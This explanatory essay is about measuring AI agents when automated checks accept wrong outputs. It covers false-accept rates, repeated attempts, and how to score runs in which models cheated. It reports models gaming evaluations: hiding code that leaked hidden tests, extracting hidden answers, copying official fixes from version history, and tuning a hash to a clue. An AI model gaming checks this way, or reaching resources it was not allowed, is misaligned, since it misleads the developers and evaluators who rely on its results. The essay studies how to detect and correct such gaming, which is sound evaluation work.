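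Systems differ in how often they game checks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that cheating rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from a tracker by the security company Gray Swan, which range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. These rates measure how often a model cheats, whereas f is how often its wrong outputs get past a particular check. But the rates vary so widely that it is unsafe to assume the same f for every model.

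Training a system on the check, or searching for outputs that pass it, can also raise f. Suppose a developer measures f as 5%, then trains system A on the check. The system is still right 30% of the time, but 40% of its wrong outputs now pass. The pass rate rises from 30.5% to 55%, and correcting the new rate with the old f gives an estimated accuracy of 59%. The developer would conclude that accuracy had almost doubled, when the system had only become better at producing wrong outputs that pass.

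Zhong and colleagues' audit is an extreme case. They instructed three leading models to pass agent tasks without solving them, and a judge model classified 75% of the 4,848 passes as hacks. Models with ordinary instructions would presumably hack less, but the audit shows that a pass can be weak evidence of a correct solution when a system is looking for loopholes. The evaluator therefore has to measure f on wrong outputs that the system under test produces after its training. Measuring it on mutants or an older model's mistakes may give a value that is far too low.

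### The effect of repeated attempts

Many evaluations allow several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt passes. If a system cannot solve a task at all, each attempt still has a chance f of passing. With n independent attempts, the chance of at least one false accept is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

For f = 0.05 and 50 attempts, this is about 92%.

The effect of repeated attempts depends on whether false accepts are independent across attempts. An average f of 5% could also mean that 5% of the tasks have a test so weak that every wrong output passes, while the other tests make no errors. Then 50 attempts would produce a false accept on 5% of the unsolvable tasks, the same as one attempt. Real checks usually fall between this case and full independence. An evaluator can find out where a check falls by counting the different tasks that produce false accepts.

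When a system can solve a task, more attempts make a pass more likely but don't make the first pass more likely to be correct. If attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p, the chance that the first pass is correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where s is the chance that a correct output passes and f is the chance that an incorrect one does. This holds however many failures came before the pass. Across a whole benchmark, though, first passes become less reliable as the number of attempts grows, because the system soon passes the tasks it can solve and most of the later first passes come from tasks it can't.

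A hypothetical benchmark with 80 easy tasks, which the system gets right 90% of the time, and 20 tasks it cannot solve illustrates the effect. The check again has s = 0.9 and f = 0.05. The last column of the table assumes that accepting a wrong output does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks passed | Correct | Wrong | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
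| 1 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 1.4 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 2.4 | 67.1 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 3.3 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 98.5 | 79.5 | 19.0 | 3.7 |

Fifty attempts give an almost perfect score, but the system solves hardly any more tasks than it does with three. Given this penalty for errors, it should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts use no resources.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real models. They examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed the tests. The models had to pass the original tests for the HumanEval and MBPP exercises. The researchers then used the larger test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge which passing programs were correct.

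Models that did worse on their first attempt also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. This limits how much repeated attempts can help. For example, if 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it can never match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, however many attempts the weak model makes. Several of the models tested fell short of GPT-4o for this reason.

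The formula predicts much of the result. A weaker model has a smaller p, so a larger share of its passes would be wrong even if its wrong programs passed the tests no more often than a strong model's. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests, which may also be true.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs and calculated the best number of attempts. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and they could not explain the difference.

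The experiment covers short programming exercises and models from 2024 or earlier, and much of the effect came from a subset of exercises with poor tests. SpecBench, a later study of larger programs, also found that weaker models had larger gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. Stroebl and colleagues expected false accepts to harm training too, by adding wrong examples to data that developers select with a check. Zhang's later study found almost no such harm when small models trained on MBPP's original tests, but it used the check as a reward rather than to select training data.

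### One model with three time horizons

The formulas treat each output as right or wrong, but a run in which the model cheated is harder to classify. METR (2026) encountered such runs in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph*, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

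METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

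| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure gives the model credit only for work it did legitimately. This is reasonable for measuring what the model will do when left alone, but it underestimates ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly. Counting cheating as success overestimates ability, because it gives a model that read the answer the same credit as one that worked it out.

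Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have done about as well on them as on its other runs. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, discarding those runs removes failures and raises the estimate. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the result, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

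The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Suppose a model solves one of those five honestly, cheats on three and fails the other. Its success rate on them is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. All three depend on whether METR detected every case of cheating, and the rate of cheating may depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. The highest figure is also well beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. Even without cheating, strong models are hard to measure with the suite, because METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval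 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

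METR updated its task suite in November 2026. The new version includes tasks that take people far longer to complete, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can narrow the confidence intervals, but evaluators still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated.

### Auditing the passes

An evaluator can also read the records of passing runs and remove the passes that the system did not earn. In September 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* reported on 3,810 passing runs from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. Judge models sorted the runs into legitimate passes, deliberate exploitation, and other unearned passes. Exploitation counted as deliberate only if it was knowing and relevant to the grade. The other unearned passes mostly reflect weak checks.

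In one example of exploitation, the answer to a task was a hash, a string of characters computed from data, and the instructions revealed its first six characters. The agent made up a constant that produced a hash starting with those six characters, and submitted the result. It had no other reason to choose that constant, which is evidence that it tuned its answer to the clue.

In another task, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. The check passed it anyway. The agent had not earned the pass under the benchmark's rules, but nothing suggested that it had tried to get around the check. In such a case, the evaluator should fix the check or the task statement and has no reason to accuse the model of cheating.

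The largest differences between models appeared on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. The table covers the models that had one attempt per task. The last column is calculated from the others and counts every unearned pass as a failure.

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Deliberate exploitation | Other unearned passes | Earned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 (74%) | 39 | 0 | 13 (19%) |
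| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 4 | 0 | 32 (46%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 (100%) | 2 | 29 | 73 (70%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 (100%) | 71 | 2 | 31 (30%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 (92%) | 0 | 4 | 92 (88%) |

Fable 5 is far ahead of Fable 5.1 on raw pass rate but far behind on earned passes. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both have perfect pass rates, the first mostly because of weak checks and the second mostly because it exploited the environment. Their perfect scores also suggest that the sample favoured tasks they could pass, so these percentages don't describe the whole benchmark.

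The most common exploit was looking up the official repair in the project's stored version history. Across all five benchmarks, the number of such cases fell from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to one for GPT-6 Astra. The Scale AI researchers do not credit this drop to better behaviour, because the runs differed in whether models could access the history and the internet, and a model that couldn't reach the repair couldn't copy it.

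Deliberate exploitation was much less common on the other benchmarks. The highest rate was 12.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1. No model exceeded 3.8% on MCP Atlas, a test of how agents use software tools. But an audit that counts only deliberate exploitation can miss most unearned passes. Of the 21 Fable 5 passes used for comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, 2 were deliberate exploits and another 8 were unearned for other reasons.

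The counts also allow a rough estimate of f for each model. If every failed run was wrong and every unearned pass counts as a wrong output, f is the number of unearned passes divided by the total of unearned passes and failures. On MCP Atlas, where six models each attempted the same 500 tasks once, the estimates range from 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra to 8.6% for Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, they are 11% for Fable 5.1 and 68% for Fable 5, so no single value of f could correct both models' scores.

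The results depend on how strictly the auditors judge. The two researchers labelled 39 passes by hand and agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 cases. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.25 out of 1, because one answer was much more common than the other. The same researcher was stricter in all five disagreements. The audit examined only passes, so it can detect false accepts but not false rejects.

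Counting every exploit as a failure leaves open whether the model could have done the task honestly, a question METR also faced. The researchers tested this in a few cases by removing the shortcut and rerunning the task. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had copied the official fix from the version history. After the researchers removed the fix from the history, new runs passed legitimately. In a task from Agents' Last Exam, three models had downloaded an existing description of a robot instead of working it out from the supplied files. Each model then had three new attempts without internet access, and only one of the nine succeeded.

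A rerun therefore provides evidence unavailable from any of METR's three counting rules, as long as the shortcut is really gone. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, the first repair blocked the recorded exploit but left a copy of the hidden test elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it.

### What to report with the score

A report of a pass rate, such as 30.5% for an agent that passes 61 of 200 tasks, should also give the check's error rates, the number of attempts, the result of an audit of the passes, and the rule for scoring gamed runs.

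Readers need the sample sizes behind the error rates. If the check passed 90 of 100 correct outputs (s) and 5 of 100 wrong ones (f), the corrected rate is 30%. But 5 in 100 is consistent with a true f between about 2% and 11%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 25% to 32% even if s were known exactly. Readers also need to know who produced the wrong outputs, since an f measured on another model's mistakes may not apply.

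The report should state how many attempts the agent had at each task and what it learned between them. It should say whether a task counted as solved if any attempt passed, or only if the agent's chosen submission passed. If one model had three attempts and another had one, the report should also give the first model's single-attempt score. The same applies to an audit that marks a task as exploited if any attempt exploited it, because extra attempts raise the exploitation rate too.

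For the audit, the report should state how many passes were examined, how they were chosen, and whether the reviewers were people or models. Finding no unearned passes in a random sample of 60 is compatible with a true rate of unearned passes of about 5%. If the reviewers examine all 61 passes and find seven unearned, four of them deliberate, the report should give both numbers. A sample of the failures is also worth examining, because that is the only way to learn how often the check rejected correct work.

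The evaluator should decide how to score gamed runs before seeing the results, and also publish the score under the other options. With four deliberate exploits in 200 tasks, the choice hardly matters: the score is 28.5% if they count as failures, 29.1% if they are discarded, and 30.5% if they count as successes. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the time horizon from 11 hours to over 270 hours.
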